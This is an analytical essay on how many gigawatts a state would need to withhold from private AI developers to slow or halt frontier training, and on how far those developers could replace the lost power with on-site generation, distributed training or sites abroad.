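Many important methods came from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods behind the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the computation used in the papers that introduced them. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the methods, as would a limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

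Eight H100s need about 12 kW, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and restrictions on large data centers would not affect an experiment of that size. But among methods that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that a typical new method will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and thinks a limit at that level might slow progress. However, 1,000 H100s need about 1.5 MW, or 0.15 percent of the power of a 1 GW site.

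These figures understate how much computing power research takes. Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced successful methods, leaving out failed ideas and much of the later work to confirm that a method works on large models. Developers find larger experiments worthwhile, since final training runs take only a small part of their spending on research compute. But researchers with less computing power would probably use it more carefully, and might look for methods that suit smaller systems.

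A small experiment can also fail to show how valuable a method is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain reported for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. The improvements and the switch to the Transformer together gave a gain of about 8-fold.

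The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model, at different sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending this trend to the larger models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more data.

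On this account, much of the apparent progress from new methods came from two old ones, whose benefit grew as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including energy shortages, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates that if computation had stayed at a million trillion operations per run, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

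The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and according to Epoch AI's guide, the results for large models extend the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test better data or cover reinforcement learning. A frontier developer would also not be in the position Forethought describes, because its models are already very large. Grok 4's training took about 500 million times as many operations as the run in that example. Under a freeze, such a developer would keep all the benefits its methods already have at that size and miss only the additional benefits of growing further.

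A freeze could still make it harder to identify the next important method. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A method could also look useless in small models but help a great deal in large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether methods carry over from small models to large ones as central to how far AI can advance through better methods alone.

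If a state capped one developer, or all those in one country, they could still use methods that others published. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3, and even that share may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Secrecy at the leading laboratories would limit how many outside methods were available.

### Researchers in place of chips

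People can make up for some lost computing power by designing better experiments and choosing more carefully which to run. Whitfill and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding researchers to their model. They assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and used an earlier estimate that labor contributes about two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods, and experiments one-third. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small because the developer still has less computation for training.

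AI systems could increase research labor much faster than hiring can, and some evidence suggests they already help. *AI software progress*, an index of Epoch AI's research, reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This measures only programming, which is one part of AI research.

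The effect of much more labor depends on how well it can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a large number of AI researchers could compensate for having few chips, but if research requires both, the added researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how substitutable the two are, using data on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The question remains open, and Ho's guide of February 2026 listed the strength of compute bottlenecks among the field's large unsolved problems.

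*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, examines whether automated AI research could speed itself up, with each generation of AI finding better methods for the next. It concludes that if this can happen, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A state that withheld power would then have little control over the outcome, because developers could make great progress with the chips they already had.

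Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the main objection, from Epoch AI, that if research labor and experiments each need the other, progress can accelerate only until computing power runs short. Ho also expects strong bottlenecks, though not strong enough to rule out an acceleration, and notes that they may matter less for progress that comes from better data. In July 2026, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI added that even with millions of automated researchers, a developer would have to divide the work among them and combine the results, which could also limit progress.

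The next table shows how much of its former speed a developer would keep if its power stopped growing. Speed means growth in capability on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes that research compute had been growing 4.2-fold a year and that new chips improve by 40 percent a year. The last three rows use the model from Whitfill and colleagues and show the rates at which progress eventually settles.

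| Assumption about methods | Chips never replaced | Chips regularly replaced |
|---|---|---|
| They improve sixfold a year, however much compute the developer has | 56% | 66% |
| They depend only on experiments | 0% | 23% |
| They depend on experiments and a human staff that grows 1.6-fold a year | 14% | 34% |
| They depend on experiments and on human and AI labor that together grow tenfold a year | 67% | 87% |

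The tenfold growth in the last row is only an illustration, and it may be too high under a power limit. AI researchers also run on chips, so a capped developer that used more of them would have less power for experiments and training. It could avoid this only if the AI researchers came to need much less power or became much better at their work. The model also assumes that labor can substitute for experiments fairly easily. If it can't, the percentages in that row would be lower.

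If a state capped only one developer, the result would probably be closer to the first row, because other companies would keep running large experiments and the developer could adopt many of their methods. If the state capped every private developer, and foreign laboratories and the state's own project kept their methods secret, the second and third rows would be more realistic until AI systems could do much more of the research.

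## What counts as stalling, and how many gigawatts each meaning requires

The number of gigawatts a government would need to withhold depends on what it means by stalling. A developer whose power stops growing can still make progress with better chips and methods. A government that only wants its own project to stay ahead could accept a good deal of private progress, but one that wants a halt could not.

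### Four meanings of stalling

1. One run is blocked. The state denies a particular training run the power it needs and leaves the developer's other power alone.
2. Growth is halved. Private power keeps growing but takes twice as long to double.
3. Power is frozen. Private developers keep the power they have and get no more.
4. Progress stops. Private power falls fast enough to cancel the gains from better chips, longer runs and better methods.

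Each meaning corresponds to a yearly factor by which the state lets private power change. The factor for a freeze is 1. For a blocked run it is 0, while the developer's other power grows as before. If power would have grown by a factor of g each year and the state allows only f, then after t years:

Power withheld = starting power × (gᵗ − fᵗ)

If the state halves growth on a logarithmic scale, power grows each year by the square root of its normal factor. Power that normally grows 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, would instead grow 1.61-fold (√2.6) and double about every 17 months. Halving the percentage growth rate would be a milder limit, because growth would fall from 160 percent a year to 80 percent, a factor of 1.8.

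The factor that stops progress depends on everything else that makes a run more productive:

Effective compute = power × run duration × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency

If the last three keep rising, effective compute stays level only when power falls just as fast:

f = 1 ÷ (yearly gain in duration × yearly gain in hardware efficiency × yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency)

This assumes that methods keep improving no matter how little computing power developers have. If methods improve only in proportion to the growth of computation, their gains eventually end once computation stops growing. The state then has to offset only the gains from duration and hardware, so it can cut power more slowly.

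### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a leading training run draws 1 GW at the start of 2028, the low end of EPRI's forecast for that year, and that the developer finds no substitute for the power it loses. The example also assumes that, without interference, the power for such runs grows 2.6-fold a year, hardware efficiency 1.4-fold, duration 1.15-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The first three rates multiply to about 4.2, which matches the past growth of training computation. The threefold rate for algorithmic efficiency is the long-run historical estimate, and several newer estimates are higher.

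By the start of 2030, the leading run would normally need 2.6 × 2.6 = 6.8 GW. This example is fairly cautious, since Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue.

| Meaning of stalling | Yearly factor for power | Power allowed at the start of 2030 | Power withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 2.6 | 6.8 GW | none |
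| One run blocked | 0 for that run | none for that run | up to 6.8 GW |
| Growth halved | 1.61 | 2.6 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Power frozen | 1 | 1 GW | 5.8 GW |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve in proportion to compute | 0.62 | 0.39 GW | 6.4 GW |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve regardless of compute | 0.21 | 0.04 GW | 6.7 GW |

A state could block the 2030 run by withholding less than the full 6.8 GW, because a run with too little power would take so long that the developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. In the example, runs lengthen from 100 days in 2025 to about 200 by 2030. If the longest worthwhile run is a little over 14 months, the developer needs at least 3.1 GW, so the state has to withhold 3.7 GW. But at the example's own rates, chips and methods together improve 4.2-fold a year, which shortens the limit to about eight months. The state would then need to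 withhold only 1.4 GW.

Halving growth would therefore also block a run of this size. With 2.6 GW, the run would take about 520 days, longer than either limit. The developer would probably train a smaller model instead. If the state withheld only the run's power, the developer could move chips from other work, since a leading run uses only about a tenth of the developer's chips.

### What a freeze leaves

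Normally, effective compute in the example grows 12.6-fold a year. With power frozen, the developer can still install better chips, train for longer and improve its methods. If methods improve as fast as before, effective compute grows 1.4 × 1.15 × 3 = 4.8-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the developer keeps 62 percent of its former growth rate:

ln(4.83) ÷ ln(12.56) = 0.62

If methods improve in proportion to compute, only the growth in computation matters. That falls from 4.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, and capability rises at 33 percent of its former pace:

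ln(1.61) ÷ ln(4.19) = 0.33

After two years at 62 percent, the developer would be about nine months behind, with the effective compute it would otherwise have had in late March 2029. At 33 percent, it would be about 16 months behind.

The 33 percent figure is too low for the first two years, though, because it is the pace at which progress eventually settles. Whitfill and colleagues, whose model supplies the link between methods and compute, leave the transition to a new pace out of their forecasts because they estimate that it is half complete within months. That is reasonable while compute grows quickly, but the transition is much slower under a freeze. If their model's β, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, equals 1, half of the transition takes about eight months at the example's normal growth and nearly two years after a freeze. The developer would then make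 about 47 percent of its normal progress over the first two years and end them about a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

If a state halved the growth of power, the developer would keep 81 percent of its pace of progress if methods improve regardless of compute, and 67 percent if they improve in proportion to it. To halve the pace of progress, the state would have to cut power by 27 percent a year in the first case, which means shutting down working equipment, but could let power grow by 27 percent a year in the second. By the start of 2030, it would be withholding 6.2 GW in the first case and 5.1 GW in the second.

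Whitfill and Wu tried to measure that reliance and got contradictory results from their two models. In the first, research labor and compute can substitute for each other, so a developer could make up for a freeze with more researchers. The second accounted for the size of the leading models, and therefore for how much compute a realistic experiment required. In that model, labor and compute are complements, meaning that each is needed to make use of the other.

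### Stopping progress

If methods improve regardless of compute, the state has to cut power by about 79 percent a year to stop progress. Starting from the 1 GW run of 2028, that leaves 0.21 GW after one year and 43 MW by the start of 2030, about twice what GPT-4 needed in training. If methods improve in proportion to compute, the state has to cut power by 38 percent a year, which leaves 0.62 GW after one year and 0.39 GW after two.

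These cuts add little to the total, because a freeze already withholds 5.8 of the 6.8 GW. A state that wants to stop progress has to withhold only another 0.6 to 1 GW, but this power has to come from sites that are already working. A state can freeze power by refusing new connections, which lets developers keep the electricity they already use. To stop progress, it also has to switch off equipment that a company has paid for and may be using to serve customers, and it has to cut deeper every year.

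If methods depend on compute, progress would continue for some time under a cut of 38 percent a year, because the cut only holds computation constant and developers could still run some experiments to improve their methods. In the model where β equals 1, the state would have to cut the run's power to roughly 0.16 GW by the start of 2030 to keep effective compute constant throughout, which is much closer to the harsher of the two estimates.

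The assumption behind the 79 percent cut may be too generous to a developer that is losing power. Gundlach and colleagues argue that new methods made developers who kept building larger models tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who stayed small improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware improvement. If so, a developer forced down to 43 MW would lose part of the benefit of its existing methods as its models shrank, and a smaller cut would be enough to stall it. It is unclear how much smaller, because Gundlach and colleagues measured what happens as models grow, mostly using very small ones.

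The error could also go the other way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a roughly even chance that automated AI research would keep speeding itself up. This happens if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, as it generally has in several areas. Those areas may be a poor guide to frontier AI, where experiments need far more computing power than most software research.

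If research accelerated in this way, no fixed yearly cut would stop progress for long. Algorithmic efficiency might rise threefold in one year, tenfold in the next and by even more after that, so the state would have to cut power by a larger factor each year. The proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues would also no longer hold, because it assumes that only experiments limit how fast methods improve.

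### Other values for the inputs

The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time. In each pair of percentages, the first applies if methods improve regardless of compute, and the second if they improve in proportion to it.

| Case | Withheld by a freeze, start of 2030 | Pace left after a freeze | Yearly cut in power that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.8 GW | 62% / 33% | 79% / 38% |
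| Algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year | 5.8 GW | 70% / 33% | 90% / 38% |
| Developers never replace chips | 5.8 GW | 49% / 10% | 71% / 13% |
| Power would have grown 2.2-fold a year | 3.8 GW | 67% / 38% | 79% / 38% |
| Power would have grown 2.9-fold a year | 7.4 GW | 60% / 31% | 79% / 38% |

Faster algorithmic progress makes a freeze less effective only if that progress continues without more compute. In that case, a sixfold annual rate raises the developer's remaining pace from 62 to 70 percent, and a tenfold rate raises it to 74 percent. To stop progress at the sixfold rate, a state would have to reduce the run to about 11 MW by the start of 2030. If algorithmic progress does depend on more compute, the developer keeps a third of its pace under a freeze, whether its methods had been improving threefold or sixfold a year.

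Chip replacement matters more. A developer that kept its 2028 chips would progress at 49 percent of its former pace if improvements in methods did not depend on compute, and at only 10 percent if they did. That 10 percent would come entirely from lengthening training runs, which can't continue for many years.

How often developers normally replace their chips depends partly on how long AI servers last. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study for the Department of Energy, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume an average of five years and test values from 4 to 5.5. They note that some experts report high failure rates and lifetimes of one to three years in some deployments, while other AI servers have run for more than five years.

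A fast-growing fleet has few old chips. If a fleet had grown 2.6-fold a year until the start of 2028, chips that turned five by 2030 would make up only about 6 percent of its capacity. A developer that followed the normal replacement schedule would therefore gain almost nothing from new hardware during a two-year freeze. To reach the higher figures, it would have to discard chips that still worked, which it might well do because power would be scarcer than chips. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) lists faster replacement as one way the industry could fit more computation into limited power.

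The gain from each replacement also varies. According to EPRI, Nvidia's B200 chip is about 62 percent more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU, an AI chip, is 67 percent more efficient than a model from just over a year earlier. If every generation improved at the B200's rate, a freeze would leave 61 or 28 percent of the former pace. At the TPU's rate, it would leave 64 or 39 percent.

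The number of gigawatts depends more on how fast the leading run grows and how large it is. A freeze withholds 3.8 GW if the run's power would have grown 2.2-fold a year, the historical rate, and 7.4 GW if it would have grown 2.9-fold a year. It withholds 4.3 GW if power would have doubled every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest single sites. If the run needed 2 GW at the start of 2028, the top of EPRI's range for that year, every gigawatt figure in the example would double.

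### Several developers at once

If five developers each had a 1 GW training run at the start of 2028, together they would need 34 GW by 2030. The state would have to withhold 21 GW to halve growth, 29 GW to freeze power use at 5 GW, and 32 to 34 GW to stop progress.

There will probably be fewer than five runs of equal size. EPRI expects several competing runs of up to 5 GW each, but rivals are often smaller than the leader. If each developer's run needed half as much power as the next larger one, all five together would need only 13 GW by 2030, and a freeze would withhold 11 GW.

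EPRI also cites a forecast that all AI models trained in 2030 will together use about five times as much computation as the largest one. Training them all would take less than five times the power, because the largest run would occupy its chips for only about 200 days. Developers who spread all the training evenly over a year could do it with about 18.5 GW. Running experiments and serving customers would take additional power.

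A freeze on each developer's largest site would take time to limit its training runs. Epoch AI's ranking of planned sites includes OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, with 1.75 GW of IT power, and Meta's Hyperion, with 1.63 GW, both due in 2028. Together with Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, they would have 9.1 GW of IT power, or about 11.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. If developers had finished these sites and were using them for five 1 GW runs when the freeze began, they could more than double the power used by those runs, which is almost 11 months of growth at the normal rate. They would have to move other work off the sites, but they would not need new connections.

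### The whole American fleet

Developers can move runs between sites and rent chips from others, so a state can be sure of limiting frontier training only if it limits the country's whole private AI fleet. The fleet grows more slowly than the largest runs. If it had 15 GW at the end of 2025, half the estimated world total, and grows by 35 to 60 percent a year, it will have 27 to 38 GW at the start of 2028 and 50 to 98 GW at the start of 2030.

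Other forecasts support a range of roughly 50 to 100 GW. Ostrovsky gives 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, and compares it with the average of 120 GW that American industry used in 2025. BloombergNEF expects 118 GW for all data centers in 2030, with AI accounting for more than half of total capacity, which would be at least 59 GW.

Smith and colleagues based their estimate on expected equipment shipments. In their main case, American data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh depending on chip sales, chip lifetimes and how heavily the servers are used. AI servers account for 55 percent of the 649 TWh and, with cooling, would draw about 46 GW on average. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use half of their grid connection capacity, so AI would need connections for about 93 GW.

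The next table applies the four meanings to the whole fleet, with limits that begin at the start of 2028. The shares are relative to the 1,350 GW of nameplate capacity the country had at the end of 2025. That total will grow by 2030, which would make the shares slightly smaller.

| Meaning of stalling | Private AI power allowed at the start of 2030 | Power withheld | Share of national capacity withheld |
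|---|---|---|---|
| One run blocked | all but that run | up to 6.8 GW | up to 0.5% |
| Growth halved | 37 to 61 GW | 13 to 37 GW | 1.0 to 2.7% |
| Power frozen | 27 to 38 GW | 22 to 60 GW | 1.7 to 4.4% |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve in proportion to compute | 11 to 15 GW | 39 to 84 GW | 2.9 to 6.2% |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve regardless of compute | 1.2 to 1.7 GW | 49 to 97 GW | 3.6 to 7.2% |

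Stopping progress requires withholding only slightly more power than a freeze does for a single run, but much more for the whole fleet. The fleet's power needs grow more slowly than a single run's, so the sites already working in 2028 make up a much larger share of what it would need in 2030. To stop progress, the state would have to shut down 17 to 37 GW of working capacity. In the harshest case, the country's private AI industry would be left with less power than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, and most of the power it lost would have been serving customers.

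A national freeze would also affect frontier developers less than the example of a single run suggests, because they could take a larger share of the frozen fleet. If they used 40 percent of it when the freeze began and outbid everyone else for the rest, they could expand 2.5-fold, which is nearly a year's growth at the leading run's rate.

If the state froze grid connections instead of the electricity that data centers use, operators could draw more power through their existing connections. Smith and colleagues report that the industry is trying to raise its use of connection capacity, which is low because operators keep spare equipment and need time for maintenance. Raising that use from 50 to 75 percent would let data centers use 50 percent more energy during the freeze.

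Refusing grid connections might not withhold the amounts in the table, either. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. At that pace, a two-year ban on connections would withhold about 20 GW, a little less than the smallest figure for a freeze. To withhold 60 GW, the state would also have to stop developers from generating their own power.

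BloombergNEF estimates that expected sales of AI chips imply 63 GW more American data center capacity by 2033 than energy constraints will let companies build. Estimates based on chip sales, including the one from Smith and colleagues, may therefore include power that developers would not have obtained anyway, and so overstate how much the state would be withholding.

### The inputs that matter most

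The number of gigawatts depends most on how fast the American fleet grows. A freeze would withhold 22 GW if the fleet would otherwise grow 35 percent a year, and 60 GW if it would grow 60 percent. Forecasters have not settled on a rate, and they revise their numbers quickly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52 percent, or about 40 GW, which is more than a state would withhold by halving growth even at the faster rate.

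The American share of the world's AI capacity is the next largest source of error. EPRI assumed half, but it cites a dataset in which the United States had 75 percent of the computing performance of known AI supercomputers, and an estimate that the country used 45 percent of all data center electricity. The supercomputer data may overstate the American share because they cover China poorly. If growth stayed the same, a freeze would withhold 34 to 90 GW at a 75 percent share and 20 to 54 GW at a 45 percent share.

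The progress a freeze would prevent depends mainly on whether methods can improve without more compute and whether developers replace working chips, rather than on either of these inputs. In the example, the remaining pace is 62 percent if methods can improve without more compute and 33 percent if they can't. A developer that stops replacing chips loses about a fifth of the progress it would otherwise make under a freeze in the first case, and more than two-thirds in the second.

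## How much withheld power developers could replace

The worked example assumed that a developer finds no substitute for the power it loses. In practice, developers can generate their own electricity, build in another region or move work abroad. If they recover a fraction r of the withheld power (the replacement share), a state that withholds W gigawatts takes away only W × (1 − r). To cause a given loss, it therefore has to withhold:

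W = required loss ÷ (1 − r)

The state can't withhold more power (W) than developers would have used. In the example, the training run would need 6.8 GW at the start of 2030, and a freeze requires a loss of 5.8 GW. If developers can replace 10 percent of the withheld power (r), the state has to withhold 6.4 GW. If they can replace more than about 15 percent, the state can't achieve a freeze even by denying the run all grid power. This threshold is the 1 GW the state means to allow divided by the 6.8 GW needed.

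| Meaning of stalling | Required loss | Withheld if r is 10% | Withheld if r is 30% | Highest r that still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halved | 4.2 GW | 4.7 GW | 6.0 GW | 38% |
| Power frozen | 5.8 GW | 6.4 GW | impossible | 15% |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve in proportion to compute | 6.4 GW | impossible | impossible | 6% |
| Progress stopped, if methods improve regardless of compute | 6.7 GW | impossible | impossible | under 1% |

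Here r includes private power plants that developers would have built anyway, because a refusal of grid power doesn't affect those plants. The value of r falls as the state withholds more power, because manufacturers can deliver only a limited number of generators a year.

### Power plants at the data center

A plant that supplies a data center directly, without going through the utility's meter, is called "behind-the-meter". A developer can install one within months, as xAI did at its first Colossus site in Memphis. It began bringing in truck-mounted gas generators in June 2024 and had chips running by early September. According to Ostrovsky, this gave xAI 140 MW in 122 days.

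xAI used the same method for Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. As Taft (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*, it installed 19 portable turbines there between late March and early May 2026, adding more than 500 MW. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, counts 1,498 MW of turbines at the two Colossus sites by mid-2026. That is more than the 1 GW of replacement power that would defeat a freeze in the example.

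Vantage, a data center company, has replaced the grid completely at a smaller site in Virginia. The local utility told Vantage that a connection would take many years, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines with a total capacity of 132 MW. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that the turbines have run day and night since September 2025 and supply all of the site's power, so r is 100 percent there.

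Many other developers have announced similar plans, but few have finished a plant. Figures for 2026 come from Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), Thomas, Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (2026), and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which uses Cleanview's data for the plants operating and under construction.

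| Count | Operating | Under construction | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, March (worldwide) | 2 GW | 7.5 GW | 114 GW |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 2 GW | 1.1 GW | about 90 GW |
| Martos, August | not counted | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Newsroom America, October | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | over 115 GW |

The counts differ partly because they include different things. Martos includes plants dedicated to data centers even if they are not behind the meter. Thomas counts a power plant as under construction only when work on the plant itself has begun. He separately lists 7.8 GW at data centers where other construction is under way. He expected about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026. Cleanview's October figure is already well above that, so either developers built faster than he expected or the firm now counts more broadly.

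Most of the planned capacity may never be built. S&P Global found 130 North American data center projects that plan to generate power on-site. They total 186 GW of data center capacity, but S&P expects on-site plants to support only 22 to 32 GW. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) gives a similar figure of 22.5 GW for new American data centers from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the capacity they are expected to add.

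Installed capacity also overstates the demand that generators can serve, because an isolated site needs spare units for breakdowns and maintenance. The cloud company Nebius, for example, ordered fuel cells with 328 MW of installed capacity to guarantee about 250 MW. At that ratio, the 20.7 GW that Cleanview lists as operating or under construction could reliably serve about 16 GW of demand.

A single large developer could still replace much of the withheld power. OpenAI's partners plan about 6 GW of on-site capacity at three Stargate sites: 2.58 GW at Frontier in Texas, 2.45 GW at Jupiter in New Mexico, and about 1 GW at Abilene. With the same allowance for spare units, those plants could supply 4.6 GW. That is 68 percent of the power needed for the run in the example, if OpenAI devoted all of it to one run. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data center planning more than 1 GW of off-grid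 power. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that the Frontier plant received its permit about a year later. Jupiter is less certain because New Mexico blocked the pipeline that would have supplied its gas.

### One training run across many sites

Developers who can't get several gigawatts in one place could train a single model across many smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10 GW training run could be split among 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable would connect the sites in a ring.

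Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would then combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text). With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete an update every 4.8 seconds.

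Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange of results. Signals take about 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and sending the update at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes another 190 milliseconds, so the exchange fits within the limit. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only about five days longer than at a single site.

The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. Organizing the work would be harder than paying for the network, because a developer would need permits, workers and materials at 23 sites and along the cable routes. Each connection would also add a possible point of failure.

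Nobody appears to have trained a frontier model over such distances. Google has split Gemini training between sites, but Epoch AI suspects that those used for Gemini 2.5 were close together. In 2025 Nvidia tested a method of this kind on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network of distant AI sites, including Fairwater Wisconsin. These examples make the 10 GW design plausible, but it would need far more sites and faster connections than any of them.

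Spreading a run across many sites lets developers use power that is available only in small amounts, but it does not add to the total supply. It is therefore most useful against a limit on the size of each site or a refusal by one utility. The largest site in Epoch AI's design provides less than 8 percent of the power, and the other 22 could continue without it. But judging by their locations, plants with about 7 of the 10 GW are in PJM's territory, so a refusal across that region would force the developer to find most of its sites elsewhere.

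If every grid operator refused, the design would add nothing to r, because its sites use plants that already serve the grid. Many of those plants run mainly during peak demand. One in Maryland produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year, but the grid needs that output on its worst days, when the data center would have to cut its use.

### Capacity abroad

Cryptocurrency miners moved abroad when China banned mining in 2021, but frontier developers need larger sites and chips that are harder to obtain. Their choice of country is also limited. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, 75 percent of the computing power in the dataset of AI supercomputers is in the United States and another 15 percent is in China.

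That leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. If their capacity grows at the same rate as America's, they will add about 13 GW for every 100 GW added in the United States. If American developers outbid everyone else for half of that, they would replace about 7 percent of what they had lost at home. But the dataset has gaps. If the United States has only half of the world's capacity, as EPRI assumed, and China still has 15 percent, developers would replace 35 percent of their loss by the same calculation.

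Individual foreign sites support the lower figure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and American developers probably could not use a Huawei site anyway. The United Arab Emirates is more open to them. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Even the full site would supply only 15 percent of the power for the example run. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that the war in Iran could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

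More foreign sites could open within a few years, and some countries, such as France, have spare electricity. But a developer could not easily add a European site to an American training run, because Epoch AI's design needs connections with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The foreign site, or a group of sites on the same continent, would therefore have to be large enough for the whole run.

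The American government can also restrict exports of advanced chips, so it could limit how much of the withheld power developers replace in other countries, which a utility or a single state could not do. Developers would then depend on chips already abroad.

### What money can buy

Developers have an unusually strong reason to pay for replacement power. In a December 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because AI developers can pay far more for it than other users. CSIS finds that developers care much more about getting electricity soon than about its price.

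A contract between Microsoft and Nebius shows how much a developer can afford. Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of AI computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. If the site ran continuously at full power, that would be about $1.30 per kilowatt-hour. The average American electricity price has stayed between roughly $0.15 and $0.20, adjusted for inflation. Most of the $1.30 must cover chips and buildings, but once a company has bought those, it loses money every day they sit idle.

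Even an expensive power plant costs far less than the data center it would supply. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes an investor who puts the cost of a gas plant at more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. That is over $3 billion per gigawatt, about a tenth of the typical cost of a one-gigawatt data center. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay, the data center would earn $3 billion in about three months.

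How much this raises r depends on how the state withholds capacity. If it uses up the headroom and electricity becomes scarce, AI developers can outbid factories and other data centers for what is left. They would keep much of their power, and other customers would bear most of the shortage. If the state refuses to connect them, developers can't buy grid power at any price and can only pay for substitutes.

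Those substitutes take time to make. According to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*, American buyers wait roughly six years for a new large gas turbine, and small nuclear reactors are 5 to 10 years away. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the wait for large transformers at two to four years. A developer with its own generators may not need the largest transformers, which mainly serve grid connections, but it still needs electrical equipment on site.

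Developers have turned to smaller machines that arrive sooner. Martos found that the capacity of engines planned for data centers had more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Crusoe's chief executive said it had already "bought all the turbines we can get". SpaceX wants to cast its own turbine blades, according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*, and Elon Musk claims this could get turbines running up to 18 months sooner.

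Anthropic reportedly paid $3.4 billion in September 2026 to take over another company's orders for up to 1.7 GW of gas generators. The original buyer had placed the orders two years earlier, and delivery could take another two. Buying existing orders can shorten one developer's wait, but it doesn't help the industry as a whole unless the original buyer would have canceled. A state that targeted one developer would face a higher r than a state that targeted all of them, because that developer could buy equipment and computing power from rivals.

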